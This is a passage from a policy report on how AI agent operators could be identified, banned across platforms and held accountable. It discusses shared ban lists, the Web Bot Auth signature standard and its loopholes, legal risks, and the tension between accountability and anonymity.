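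The draft also reduces a block's weight when servers relay it. If an administrator fully trusts a server that relays somebody else's decision, the decision keeps two-thirds of its original weight, or less if the trust is only partial. When a decision arrives by several routes, only the strongest route counts, so relaying a weak accusation through many servers can't make it look strong. Projects that import each other's Vouch denunciations could use the same kind of record.

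### Sharing leads instead of bans

The Tech Coalition, a technology industry group, launched Lantern in 2023 to let companies share "signals" about the sexual exploitation of children. A signal might be an account name, a web address, a keyword or the hash (fingerprint) of a known image. A company reviews the material by hand before uploading a signal. Members that receive the signal must investigate on their own service, and may act only if they find a breach of their own rules.

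Lantern's members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, nearly as many as in all earlier years combined, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. By the end of the year, Lantern had 31 member companies, including three financial institutions. Web addresses and hashes made up 96 per cent of the signals. Only 6,941, or 0.7 per cent, were about accounts, so Lantern is mostly a shared list of material rather than people.

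The account signals can still be very useful. Signals from the streaming site Twitch led Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to an adult who appeared to be coercing boys into making sexual images. He seemed to be the head coach at a children's football academy in Britain, and the police later arrested him. In another case, signals from Meta helped the game platform Roblox find other accounts belonging to a user it had already banned. A shared ban on agent operators would also have to identify banned operators when they use other accounts.

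Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern signals, down from 102,082 in 2024 (Tech Coalition, *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*), even though companies shared more. The drop doesn't show that Lantern became less effective, since reporting outcomes is voluntary and companies keep changing how they count. But the Tech Coalition acknowledges that offenders adapt and that some signals concern old activity that companies have already dealt with.

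Separate investigations prevent most of the copying in the example above, but they cost money. Lantern members must have trained staff to look into each lead, which a volunteer who runs a small server cannot offer. The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights for the Tech Coalition, also warned that some laws might push companies to act on every signal they receive, perhaps automatically, instead of investigating first. If they did, Lantern would become a shared ban list even though nobody had decided to make it one.

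BSR also recommended an advisory board and suggested exploring outside audits. According to BSR, members must reject signals that come directly from governments and disclose any official attempt to gain access within 14 days.

The accused person has less protection. Only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, some because of limits on how long they may keep data, but the Tech Coalition's report has no figure for accounts that members closed by mistake. Somebody who wins an appeal on one service would still have to appeal to every other service that acted on the same lead. Few people would object to this when the accusation is child abuse and a trained investigator has checked it, but it would be much harder to accept when the accused is an operator whose agent sent too many pull requests.

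### Should the address registry punish providers?

In the summer of 2026, members of a European working group on security argued about a sanction that would apply at a deeper level of the internet than any of these lists. The RIPE NCC, based in the Netherlands, hands out internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Its members are mostly internet providers and hosting companies, which can't operate without addresses. The argument began on the group's mailing list, in a thread called *Abuse mailboxes are increasingly no longer monitored*.

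Denis Walker argued that providers ignore reports of abuse because doing so has no consequences for them. His plan relied on existing lists of networks that criminals control, such as Spamhaus's DROP list, and left out the addresses of home users. If a provider's addresses stayed on an approved list for 14 consecutive days, a victim or a national security team could file the evidence with the RIPE NCC, which would send the provider a registered letter. A provider that did nothing for another 14 working days would lose the ability to change the certificates that show which networks may carry traffic for its addresses. The RIPE NCC would also mark the provider's public records "NON-COMPLIANCE".

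Serge Droz, a director of FIRST, an international association of security response teams, supported the idea. He recalled that when he and his colleagues began blocking malicious Swiss domain names, one provider had no working address for complaints, so they blocked its domain without warning. The provider fixed the address once it learned of the problem. Droz distinguished lazy providers from criminal ones and thought a credible threat could make the lazy ones improve. Usenet's administrators had relied on the same effect.

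The critics accepted that abuse was a serious problem. Doering (2026) wanted to expel providers that were provably helping criminals, but asked where the threshold lay for a provider whose customers ran neglected websites that other people exploited. He wrote that policy has to be "effective" and "adequate". Nick Hilliard (2026) pointed out that the RIPE NCC has no judicial authority across borders and must obey the law of the country where it is based. He also thought that taking addresses away was too slow to stop abuse, and too severe for anything except deliberate crime, which is a matter for the police. Leo asked who would investigate and judge, and expected higher fees.

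Walker's later version partly addressed the critics' objections. It doesn't take addresses away, and traffic keeps flowing at first. But a provider that cannot update its certificates may be unable to change its suppliers safely, so its innocent customers could still lose their connection later.

The plan also answers Leo's question less well than it seems to. Walker said that the RIPE NCC would not act as a judge and that a fixed threshold would remove human bias, but Spamhaus staff would still decide which networks to list. Under the plan, their decision would lead to an official penalty from a registry that has no competitor in its region and would not examine the evidence. Each mail server's administrator can choose whether to follow Spamhaus's advice, but a provider could not ignore the RIPE NCC.

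In August Nisbet (2026), one of the group's chairs, invited Walker to submit the plan as a formal proposal.

### What the law makes risky

An organisation that shares bans risks **defamation** claims if it says something false about the person. e360's case against Spamhaus ended without settling whether the listing was lawful. Labels that make factual claims carry the most risk. In 2023 a US appeal court let a software company sue a security firm for false advertising because the firm's product had called the company's programs "malicious" and a "threat", which the court treated as claims that could be true or false, not as opinion. An entry such as "sent 4,000 messages after we asked it to stop" is easier to defend than "fraudster", as long as the organisation that shared it kept the logs.

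Careless reporting may be a separate ground for suing. In *Rockaway Beverage, Inc. v. Wells Fargo & Co* (2019), a beverage company and its owner sued Wells Fargo and others over a MATCH listing. According to Dilendorf, a law firm that sells help with removals, the New York court allowed claims of negligence and gross negligence to go forward, which gave the company only the chance to prove them.

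Under **competition law**, one company may usually refuse a customer for almost any reason, but an agreement among rivals to refuse the same customer can be illegal. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), the US Supreme Court ruled against an alleged agreement to withhold supplies from a small appliance shop, although shoppers could buy the same goods elsewhere. The court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a buying cooperative had expelled a retailer without notice or a hearing. It held that such an expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that businesses need in order to compete.

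By that reasoning, a few dozen open-source projects could probably share bans with little risk. An agreement among the largest code-hosting sites or app stores would be much riskier, especially if the banned operator competed with one of them. This is presumably one reason Mastercard and the Tech Coalition leave the final decision to each member. That freedom makes little difference, though, if nearly every member refuses the same people.

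**Data protection** law applies wherever a list identifies a living person. In the European Union, people can ask what an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected. The law also restricts private registers of criminal offences and fully automated decisions with serious effects. Mastercard's standards for European data require acquirers to tell merchants about the possible use of MATCH when a contract ends, and to keep what they report accurate. People elsewhere may find it harder to work out whom to contact. In its MATCH privacy notice, Mastercard (2025) sends Californians to the financial institution that keeps the record, while many others can email Mastercard.

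These rights belong to people, not companies, as the ombudsman reminded L. A hobbyist who runs an agent under their own name could therefore demand to see an entry, but a two-person company that runs one might have no such right.

### Evidence, notice, appeal and expiry

A fair shared list of agent operators would need rules on four matters. Each listing should come with **evidence**, including the date, the conduct and the platform that made the decision. Without these details, other platforms can't tell whether the operator broke a rule that they also have, or whether two listings describe the same incident. Screenshots and logs can contain other people's private messages, so platforms should show them only to the people who have to make a decision.

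The operator should get notice, since L learned of its listing only after the damage had begun. But notice also warns real abusers, who may use the time to move, and it would be unwise in the kind of investigation Lantern supports. For ordinary misconduct by agents, a platform could suspend the operator first and tell them the same day, sending the message through the voucher so that it wouldn't need to know the operator's name.

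An **appeal** should go to somebody other than the platform that made the listing, and the lack of such an appeal is the main gap in MATCH. If an appeal succeeds, every platform that copied the entry must be told. In the PopSolutions draft, a withdrawal follows the same route as the original block, and any administrator can veto a block on their own server in the meantime.

**Expiry** limits the harm from errors that nobody corrects. Suppose a platform wrongly lists 198 operators every year and none of them appeals. If entries last five years, as MATCH's do, the list will eventually hold about 990 innocent operators. If they last 180 days, the default in the PopSolutions draft, it will hold about 98. Persistent abusers would also return in greater numbers, but any who resumed the abuse would soon be listed again. Platforms could keep longer terms for the few offences that justify them.

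Platforms should also face a penalty for careless listings. Mastercard can fine an acquirer for failing to report a merchant, but if an agent scheme penalised only failures to report, platforms would learn to report everyone they had doubts about. A platform whose listings keep failing on appeal could temporarily lose the right to add new ones.

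## What do today's agent identity systems prove about who is responsible?

A shared ban list works only if a platform can tell whether the operator behind a new request is on it. Most websites can't even identify the software that visits them. They rely on a program's self-reported name or its internet address, which often belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers.

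Web Bot Auth is an attempt to replace both with digital signatures. Cloudflare, whose network sits between about a fifth of the world's websites and their visitors, proposed it in May 2025. That October the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to make it a standard. The group adopted a draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

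### One signed request

Suppose a travel assistant run from helper.example wants a timetable from trains.example. Under the scheme that Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out, the assistant adds three headers to an ordinary web request:

```
GET /timetable HTTP/1.1
Host: trains.example
Signature-Agent: a="https://helper.example"
Signature-Input: a=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="a");
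    created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
    keyid="k7Qz...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: a=:mX4f...:
```

Signature-Agent gives the web address where the assistant's owner publishes its public keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which it starts and stops being valid (five minutes apart here, in seconds since 1970) and a fingerprint of the key. The last header holds the signature itself. The rest goes like this:

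1. Before sending the request, the assistant's software writes the covered parts out as a short text: the site's name, the page, its own web address, the two times and the key's fingerprint. It signs this text with its private key.
2. The site reads the Signature-Agent header and downloads a file of public keys from a fixed location on helper.example. If it has a recent copy, it uses that.
3. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches.
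4. It rebuilds the same text from the request that arrived, and checks the signature against the text and the key.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired.

If every step succeeds, the site has verified that somebody holding a key published at helper.example signed a request for this page in the last five minutes.

Web Bot Auth relies on expiry to stop impostors from reusing old signatures, because signing a fresh random number for every page would double the traffic. A site can still ask for a random number. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also warn that the smallest permitted signature covers only the site's name and the agent's address. Anyone who obtained a request signed this way could reuse the signature on the same site, for any page and with any content, until it expired. The signature would fail on every other site because it covers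 the site's name.

If the signature also covers the page, as the travel assistant's does, a thief can use a stolen signature only on that page. The body of the request, such as the text of a comment or the details of an order, is still unprotected unless the agent also signs a fingerprint of it. Agents that post or buy things should do this, though few that only read pages would need to.

Expiry doesn't help if somebody steals the key itself. The draft's only way to revoke a key is for the owner to remove it from the published file. Sites keep accepting the key until they next download the file, and the draft's sample file lets them keep a copy for a day.

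### Blaming the wrong address

At the working group's November 2025 meeting, Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address (IETF minutes, 2025). The draft now requires sites to look up an address and a key together, not the key alone.

Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at fraud.example and visits a site once, so that the site stores the key. The fraudster then sends a second request, signed with the same key, but puts helper.example in the Signature-Agent header. A site that searched its stored keys by fingerprint alone would find the key, accept the signature and blame helper.example for whatever the fraudster did next. The owner of helper.example could do nothing about it, since the site never downloaded helper.example's key file. This would be a severe bug in a scheme meant to support bans, because the site could ban helper.example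 for the fraudster's actions.

### Whose signature is it?

A site that checks an agent's signature ends up with a web address. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. DKIM signatures in email have the same limit.

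Very often the address belongs to the service that the agent runs on. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs this way, as do remote browsers, which are web browsers that a program controls in a data centre. Thousands of unrelated people may be giving instructions to agents that share one signature. If one of these people harasses a small forum and the forum bans the address, it also bans everyone else who uses the service.

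A finer-grained signature could identify the service's business customer. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes such a plan for Amazon's AgentCore, a platform on which companies build and run agents. AgentCore's browser had been signing all its traffic with one key. Amazon intended to give each customer its own key once the protocol matured, so that a site could tell one customer from another. But Cloudflare adds that the method does not identify individual users. A hobbyist's key would roughly identify the operator, but if the customer is a company that offers an assistant to a million people, the site can tell only that the user is one of them.

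The signatures deliberately do not identify the person giving the agent instructions. The working group's charter, announced in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), puts authenticating the end user out of scope. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual because sites could then track that person across the web.

The charter also leaves out programming interfaces, which software uses to exchange data with a site without loading its pages. An agent that opens pull requests will often use GitHub's interface, so even if GitHub adopted Web Bot Auth as planned, the standard might not apply to another agent like MJ Rathbun. If it did apply, the agent's operator could leave the requests unsigned. Meunier and Major insist that a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, because most requests have none.

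### Cards that agents write about themselves

A site that receives a signature from helper.example may want to know what helper.example is. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "signature agent card", a small file in which an agent's owner describes the agent. The card can give a name, a web page, a logo, a contact address, the purpose of the agent's visits, the expected number of requests per second and which instructions in robots.txt (a site's rules for bots) the agent follows.

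Nearly everything on a card is optional. It must contain at least one field, so a card with only a logo would be valid. The owner writes the card, and the format doesn't require anyone to check it. If a banned operator gives a false name and a working email address, the card will look as legitimate as anyone else's.

A registry is a plain list of web addresses that lead to such cards or to key files, and anyone can compile one. Cloudflare suggests keeping it on GitHub or sending it as an email attachment, and imagines separate registries for different kinds of agents, such as academic research agents and search agents. A site can load several registries at once, much as a mail server can consult several blocklists. A registry's publisher can also require a password to read it, in which case the operators of the agents on it may not know that their agents are listed.

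Guerreiro and colleagues let a registry's publisher notify subscribers when it adds or removes an entry, and subscribers should then download the list again to confirm the change. The message contains the action ("put" or "delete") and the agent's address, but has no field for a reason. The notice would be identical whether an agent went out of business or emptied people's bank accounts, so other platforms can learn of a removal quickly but can't tell from the notice whether it should matter to them. Mastercard's MATCH list, despite its faults, includes a reason with every entry.

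### Cloudflare's list

Anyone can publish a registry, so it matters which ones websites use. Cloudflare began listing "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for listing: end users generally direct the agent, the platform it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and the agent follows Cloudflare's policy. The first members from outside Cloudflare were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Owners apply through a form.

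Cloudflare has since folded the list into BotBase, a larger directory. For a bot to count as "Verified" there, its operator must describe it honestly and not abuse the access that verification brings, according to Lee and Becker in *Your site, your rules*. Cloudflare usually uses "operator" to mean the company behind a bot, not the person who starts a particular agent. It blocks unverified bots by default and lets verified ones in if the site allows their category, such as search, training or agents.

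A bot that breaks the rules can lose its status on every site that relies on Cloudflare's judgement. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth", because so much of the web sits behind the company. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, add that BotBase can also track badly behaved bots, which the old directory left out. This loss of status is the closest thing to network-wide exclusion that agents now face, although it usually falls on a service rather than the person using it.

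Lee and Becker also want to see past the service. They call the problem "transitive trust": a site owner may trust Stripe without trusting everybody who has connected Stripe's tools to a weekend project. Their experimental answer is a header in which a platform names the company on whose behalf it is sending a request, for example

```
Forwarded: for="openai"
```

A site could then allow or refuse that company regardless of how many trusted intermediaries it came through. The platform takes responsibility for the name it passes on, which is part of a voucher's job. That name is only as reliable as the platform's checks, and Lee and Becker concede that the system may not extend beyond users who can accept being identifiable.

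### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper?

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signing requests but objects to the Cloudflare programme built on it. To get the label that sites trust, an agent's owner had to apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removed entries whose traffic stopped. This put new or unusual agents at a disadvantage and made them depend on the approval of one company, which benefited commercially from having everyone apply to it.

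The month before signed agents appeared, Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, made a broader complaint about Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. They put Cloudflare's share of the bot protection market at over 82 per cent, and worried that it alone decided updates to its block list while it was moving into AI. They asked whether a new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners would end up on the list.

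Cloudflare lets site owners decide which bots to admit and change the defaults. Any organisation can publish a competing registry in the same format. Since August 2026 Cloudflare has told rejected applicants why it turned them down and what to fix. Previously they had to email support to find out whether anybody had looked at their application. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) reports that software now handles much of the review, checking whether the entry is a duplicate, whether the bot's name is distinctive enough and whether the claimed key or list of internet addresses works.

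The protocol is fairly open. A Google engineer co-wrote the current draft, and an Amazon engineer co-wrote the registry format. A site can check a signature without involving Cloudflare. The critics have a stronger case about defaults. Most owners of small sites will never open the settings page, so in practice Cloudflare decides for them. In July the company announced that, from 15 September 2026, sites newly joining its network would by default block agents on pages with advertisements. Such a rule makes it easy to block an honest agent that signs its requests, while one that poses as a person in a browser is more likely to get in.

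A rejected applicant cannot appeal to an outside body and can only correct the form and resubmit it to Cloudflare. Certificate authorities have the same complaint about browser makers, but there are four large browser makers, and they sometimes disagree.

### From a person to a sub-agent

An operator's instructions may pass through several agents before they reach a site. Suppose Priya, who works for the events company Larkfield, tells its booking agent to reserve 40 hotel rooms. The agent passes the job to a sub-agent, which is a browser that another company runs in a data centre. The browser then sends the order to the hotel. Larkfield and the browser company both use Web Bot Auth.

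| Link in the chain | What the hotel can check |
|---|---|
| Priya instructs Larkfield's agent | Nothing |
| Larkfield runs the agent | Whoever controls larkfield.example published the key that signed for the agent |
| The agent uses the browser | The browser forwarded a request that carried the agent's signature |
| The browser contacts the hotel | Whoever controls the browser company's address published the key that signed the request |

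Meunier and Major describe the link between agent and browser in an appendix. The browser's signature can cover the agent's signature, but it must also cover every part of the request that the agent signed. Otherwise, somebody could move both signatures to another request. They stress that the linked signatures are not evidence that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. They leave delegation, the passing of authority from one party to another, for a separate document.

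If 400 rooms are booked, the hotel can show that a request signed with Larkfield's key came through the browser company. It can't show whether Priya typed an extra zero, the agent misread her or the browser made a mistake. Larkfield's own records may show which happened, if it keeps any and is willing to produce them. If the hotel wants its money, identifying Larkfield is probably enough, because Larkfield has an address and a bank account. But if somebody had registered the Larkfield name the day before, the hotel could trace the request only to a domain.

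*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way to fill in the early links. It builds on OpenID Connect and OAuth, the standards that let people sign in to one site with an account from another. The scheme uses three signed records. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation record connects the two and states what the agent may do. Priya's delegation record might let her agent book up to 40 rooms at a given price until Friday. A hotel that received it could refuse to book 400.

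This would be a large improvement, and lawyers would recognise it as a form of authorisation. It still depends on the company that issued Priya's login. A login from her employer probably leads to a real employee, but one from a free email provider may lead to an account that somebody opened in a minute. The record also covers only the permission, not what Priya typed, so two people who gave their agents very different instructions could have identical records.

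Longer chains of delegation are harder to handle because each agent that hands on a task has to pass along only part of its authority, and the site at the end has to trust the login systems of companies it has never dealt with. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect standard, concluded in an October 2025 white paper that existing standards work reasonably well for agents inside one organisation but leave gaps when delegation crosses several.

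### What each approach ties together

Other groups are working on parts of the same problem. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) summarises a presentation of MCP Identity. This adds identity, delegation and accountability to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The minutes, from the web's main standards body, also record that the group banned bots from its mailing list after having trouble with them. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments in early 2026 on how organisations should identify and authorise software agents.

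Some designers would keep an agent's key in a tamper-resistant chip, which makes the key hard to copy even for someone who breaks into the machine. But this ties the agent only to a piece of hardware, and the owner can sell it, rent it out or buy another.

| Approach | What it ties together | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A request and a web address | Who controls the address |
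| Signature agent card | An address and its owner's description of the agent | Whether the description is true |
| Cloudflare's directory | A bot and an entry that Cloudflare has accepted | Which customer or user gave the instructions |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | A user's login, an agent and a set of permissions | Whether the login leads to a real person |
| Key in a chip | An agent and a machine | Who is using the machine |
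| Identity binding (Chan and colleagues) | An agent's actions and a person or company whose identity somebody has checked | Who does the checking, and what happens if they do it badly |

A site could require several of these approaches at once. Only identity binding links an agent to its operator in the sense used here, and Chan and colleagues describe it as a goal that various technologies could serve, not as a finished system. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed would be one version of it. Nearly all the systems that companies have deployed are near the top of the table, partly because a website can adopt them without anyone checking identity documents.

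### How far along is any of this?

The working group is behind schedule. Its charter called for finished specifications by April 2026, but it adopted its first official draft of the signing protocol only in September. At the November 2025 meeting, several experienced participants had objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem first. The June version of the registry draft still had placeholders for its privacy section and its format for controlling request rates.

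Cloudflare reported that Vercel, Shopify and Visa had all already implemented Web Bot Auth by October 2025. According to PPC Land, Visa and Mastercard built their systems for agent purchases on Web Bot Auth. Operators may be easiest to trace through payments, because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity.

The number of bots that owners submit to Cloudflare each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023, yet the BotBase directory holds only hundreds of bots that declare what they do and how they use content. Automated systems made 57.4 per cent of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in early June 2026. Many of those requests come from a few large crawlers, so the directory could cover more of the traffic than its size suggests. But almost none of the people who run OpenClaw on their own computers would have a reason to fill in Cloudflare's form. The directory describes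 companies that want websites to recognise them, and an operator like MJ Rathbun's does not want that.

### What exclusion would still need

A ban needs a durable link to the operator, which a web address does not provide. The owner of a domain can create any number of free addresses under it, such as a1.helper.example and a2.helper.example, each with its own key file. Meunier and Major closed a similar loophole by ignoring anything after a question mark in an address, since otherwise an agent could invent identities at will. They left the subdomain loophole open, and it would be hard to close. A site could treat everything under one domain as a single operator, as Google does with bulk email. But a platform may well give each customer an address under its own domain, and the site would then punish all of them for one customer's conduct.

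Only the platform can stop a banned customer from returning under a new key, because it knows who its customers are. Amazon has billing details for the companies that use AgentCore, and could refuse a second key to a customer whose first key was banned. Web Bot Auth doesn't require this. If the platform doesn't refuse, the customer can get a new identity for almost nothing, so a ban is little threat.

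Platforms would also need a common record of misconduct. The working group's charter rules out tracking or assigning reputation, and Meunier and Major define no way for one site to share its opinion of an agent with another. Registry notices, as described, don't include reasons. Cloudflare has the beginnings of such a record, but it holds the evidence and decides what counts as abuse, and a site outside its network gets at most the conclusion. A shared record would have to include what the agent did, on which site and under which rule, along with an identifier that other sites encounter. A forum that knows an offender only as "a user of this browser service" has no such identifier to report.

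Finally, these systems do little to penalise whoever vouched for a bad operator. A registry publisher that lists a swindler loses subscribers at worst. A service that signs for its customers has more at stake, because it can lose Verified status if they misbehave, and this ought to make it more selective. The threat is weaker for the biggest services, because their users would complain to a website that shut them out, just as Chrome's users would have complained if Google had dropped Symantec overnight. The only penalty Cloudflare faces for accepting a bad bot is that customers may leave.

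To close the first gap, some company would have to know who each operator is and recognise them when they come back. Meunier and Major advised against keys for individuals because they wanted to avoid this. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) goes further, with credentials that would show a site only that an agent belongs to an approved group.

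## Can operators be held to account without giving up anonymity?

If every operator had to give platforms a name, the platforms could have identified the person behind MJ Rathbun. They would also know the names of all the operators who have harmed nobody, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### Who loses when every operator has a name

Some journalism works only if the site being investigated does not know who is visiting. *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, gives examples. The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated competitors. The Markup used crawlers that identified themselves as Firefox browsers, so they received the pages a shopper would have seen. ProPublica used a program that imitated a customer and found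 that Amazon steered shoppers towards more expensive products. If Amazon had known who was making the requests, it could have refused them or returned more flattering results.

Researchers who test platforms run the same risk. Facebook closed the accounts of people who had used automated tools to study misinformation there, and demanded that they withdraw published work.

An archive can usually give its name without danger. The Internet Archive (2026) points out that libraries use crawlers to preserve websites that are disappearing. But if such a crawler identified itself, a site owner who didn't want copies kept could block it with one line in a settings file.

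Being identified is more dangerous for someone who lives under a hostile government and uses an agent to copy a ministry's announcements before the ministry changes them, or to post for a banned newspaper. The police need to find only one platform that holds the operator's name. Hobbyists face milder risks, such as angry strangers contacting their employer because a weekend project went wrong. Shambaugh kept his clues about the Rathbun operator private for much the same reason.

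### The fight over unnamed crawlers

In June 2026 the EFF objected to Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing AI agents' web requests. It approved of the working group's effort to protect sites from bots that overload them. But it argued that signatures would also help sites block competitors, dissidents and anyone who had not paid for access, which would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups.

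Sites are supposed to draw no conclusion from a missing signature, but Cloudflare already blocks unverified bots by default, so the EFF's worry is realistic. Sites could block bots before the protocol existed, but the protocol made blocking more accurate, which also lets a site admit an archive's crawler while refusing an impostor.

The second dispute is about a New York bill against "stealth crawlers". The legislature passed it on 5 June 2026, and by mid-October it was still waiting for the governor's signature, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*. The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) covers any software that visits a news site, and mentions AI agents by name. The software must identify itself, its version and the company behind it, and disclose every possible use of the site's content. An operator could owe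 up to $15,000 a day for each violation if its crawler doesn't do this and is run in a way that would burden the site or cause it economic harm.

Only the state's attorney general could sue under the bill. But before any lawsuit is filed, a publisher could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering an internet provider to identify a suspected violator. The bill sets no standard of evidence for this request, and Martinez and colleagues find no apparent limit on what the publisher may do with the name.

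Publishers have good reason to complain about anonymous crawlers. The News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation* describes local newspapers and broadcasters receiving millions of visits a day from disguised crawlers. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* explains that such a crawler can look like an ordinary reader, so the publisher doesn't know who is taking its articles or why. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports that the Alliance, a trade association, also wrote a similar federal bill, which three members of the House of Representatives introduced in July.

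The EFF wants New York's governor to veto the bill. It says the law would make it illegal to crawl news sites without revealing who is responsible, but this summary omits the condition about harm. That condition is loose, because a publisher could argue that an unpaid licence fee is economic harm. The EFF has a stronger objection to the subpoenas, which would let a newspaper unmask a critic on suspicion alone.

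The bill would also do less for accountability than it seems to, because the label it requires names only the software and the company that makes it. An agent like MJ Rathbun could truthfully announce that it ran on OpenClaw, and its operator would stay unknown until somebody obtained a subpoena.

The EFF argues that the real problem is overaggressive crawling, and that sites should use technical measures against it instead of unmasking people. This seems to describe the harm correctly. But a site can slow an aggressive visitor only if it can tell which requests come from that visitor, and it cannot do so when a crawler poses as thousands of separate readers. Sites therefore need visitors to provide something that links their requests, though it need not be a name.

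### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried compulsory identification nationwide between 2007 and 2012. People had blamed anonymous abuse for several celebrity suicides, and from July 2007 the largest websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post. The rule first covered portals with 300,000 daily users and news sites with 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

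Users could still post under nicknames, but the site checked their identities, usually through a credit-rating agency that compared their names with their resident registration numbers, phones or credit cards. The site then had to keep the record until six months after the post came down. Investigators could ask for it, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023).

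The rule reduced abuse only slightly by the government's own measure. Poynter (2012) quotes a report that the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found a fall of only 0.9 per cent in malicious comments. A more detailed study, Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a clearer effect in one place. Cho and Kim searched about two million posts from the political board of a large portal for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions. They compared periods of 60 days and six months before and after the rule began, and made the same comparisons for the previous year as a check.

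The share of abusive posts on the portal fell, and the rule did not seem to reduce how much people posted. On a newspaper's site that already displayed real names, nothing changed. Nearly all the improvement came from people who posted often. This fits the earlier model of exclusion, since regular users of a board have more to lose there. The regulars may also have learned to insult politicians in words that were not on the list.

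In July 2011 hackers stole the names, phone numbers and email addresses of about 35 million users of the South Korean sites Nate and Cyworld, and the government then decided to scrap its real-name rule (Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011)). The rule was only partly to blame. Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up before the law required it, and the regulator did not apply the rule to social networks such as Cyworld. Still, the government had ordered many sites to keep the kind of record that thieves want.

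The Constitutional Court of Korea struck down the real-name rule in August 2012. The country's regulator had argued that the rule left anonymous speech safe because nobody's name became public. The court disagreed, because a writer who must reveal their identity to the website has already lost the freedom to speak anonymously. It rejected the claim that the rule amounted to censorship, since officials did not select posts by their content. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reported that the judges were unanimous and found that fear of punishment had discouraged people from voicing dissent.

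The court returned to the subject in 2022 and voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

The rule also did not reach everyone while it was in force. In 2009 YouTube disabled uploads for anyone whose country setting was "Korea" and claimed that this put it outside the rule. An operator of AI agents could move to a foreign service even more easily.

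### A lasting pseudonym with a deposit

Websites in South Korea had to hold names because the law was meant to enable prosecution. If the aim is only to keep a misbehaving operator out, platforms need to be able to recognise the operator, and several designs allow this without a public name.

The simplest way to do this is to back a pseudonym with a bond, an idea Friedman and Resnick considered. The operator deposits money with an intermediary and receives a signed credential for a public key, which is the same on every platform. If the operator misbehaves, the platform files a complaint, somebody rules on it, and the operator may lose both the deposit and the pseudonym.

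A deposit costs honest operators much less than an entry fee. If the $1,700 that would deter the operator in the earlier example is a deposit, an honest operator loses only the interest, or $85 a year at 5 per cent. But a student who doesn't have $1,700 can't join either way.

The pseudonym also builds up a history. Forums, shops and code-hosting sites that share records can piece together everything done with the key, and a single slip, such as giving a delivery address, links that whole history to a name. The operator could use a different pseudonym on each site, but then a ban on one would not apply on the others.

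### Escrowed identity

Under an escrow, someone trustworthy holds the operator's name and releases it only for a good reason. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed works this way, with one organisation holding the records. China has built a version that splits the records between two organisations. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe this system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. It was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. Several of them work for the bodies that run it, and because they wrote before the launch, they have no results from real use.

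For an individual, it works as follows:

1. The person proves who they are, once, to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The checks include a face scan.
2. The ministry's service sends the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number for this person but no name. The same person would have a different number at any other organisation.
3. The person registers an agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential linking the agent to a verified person.
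4. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service learns that a real person stands behind the agent, but not who it is, and keeps the proof as evidence.
5. If the agent does harm, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number, and then orders the ministry to turn the number into a name.

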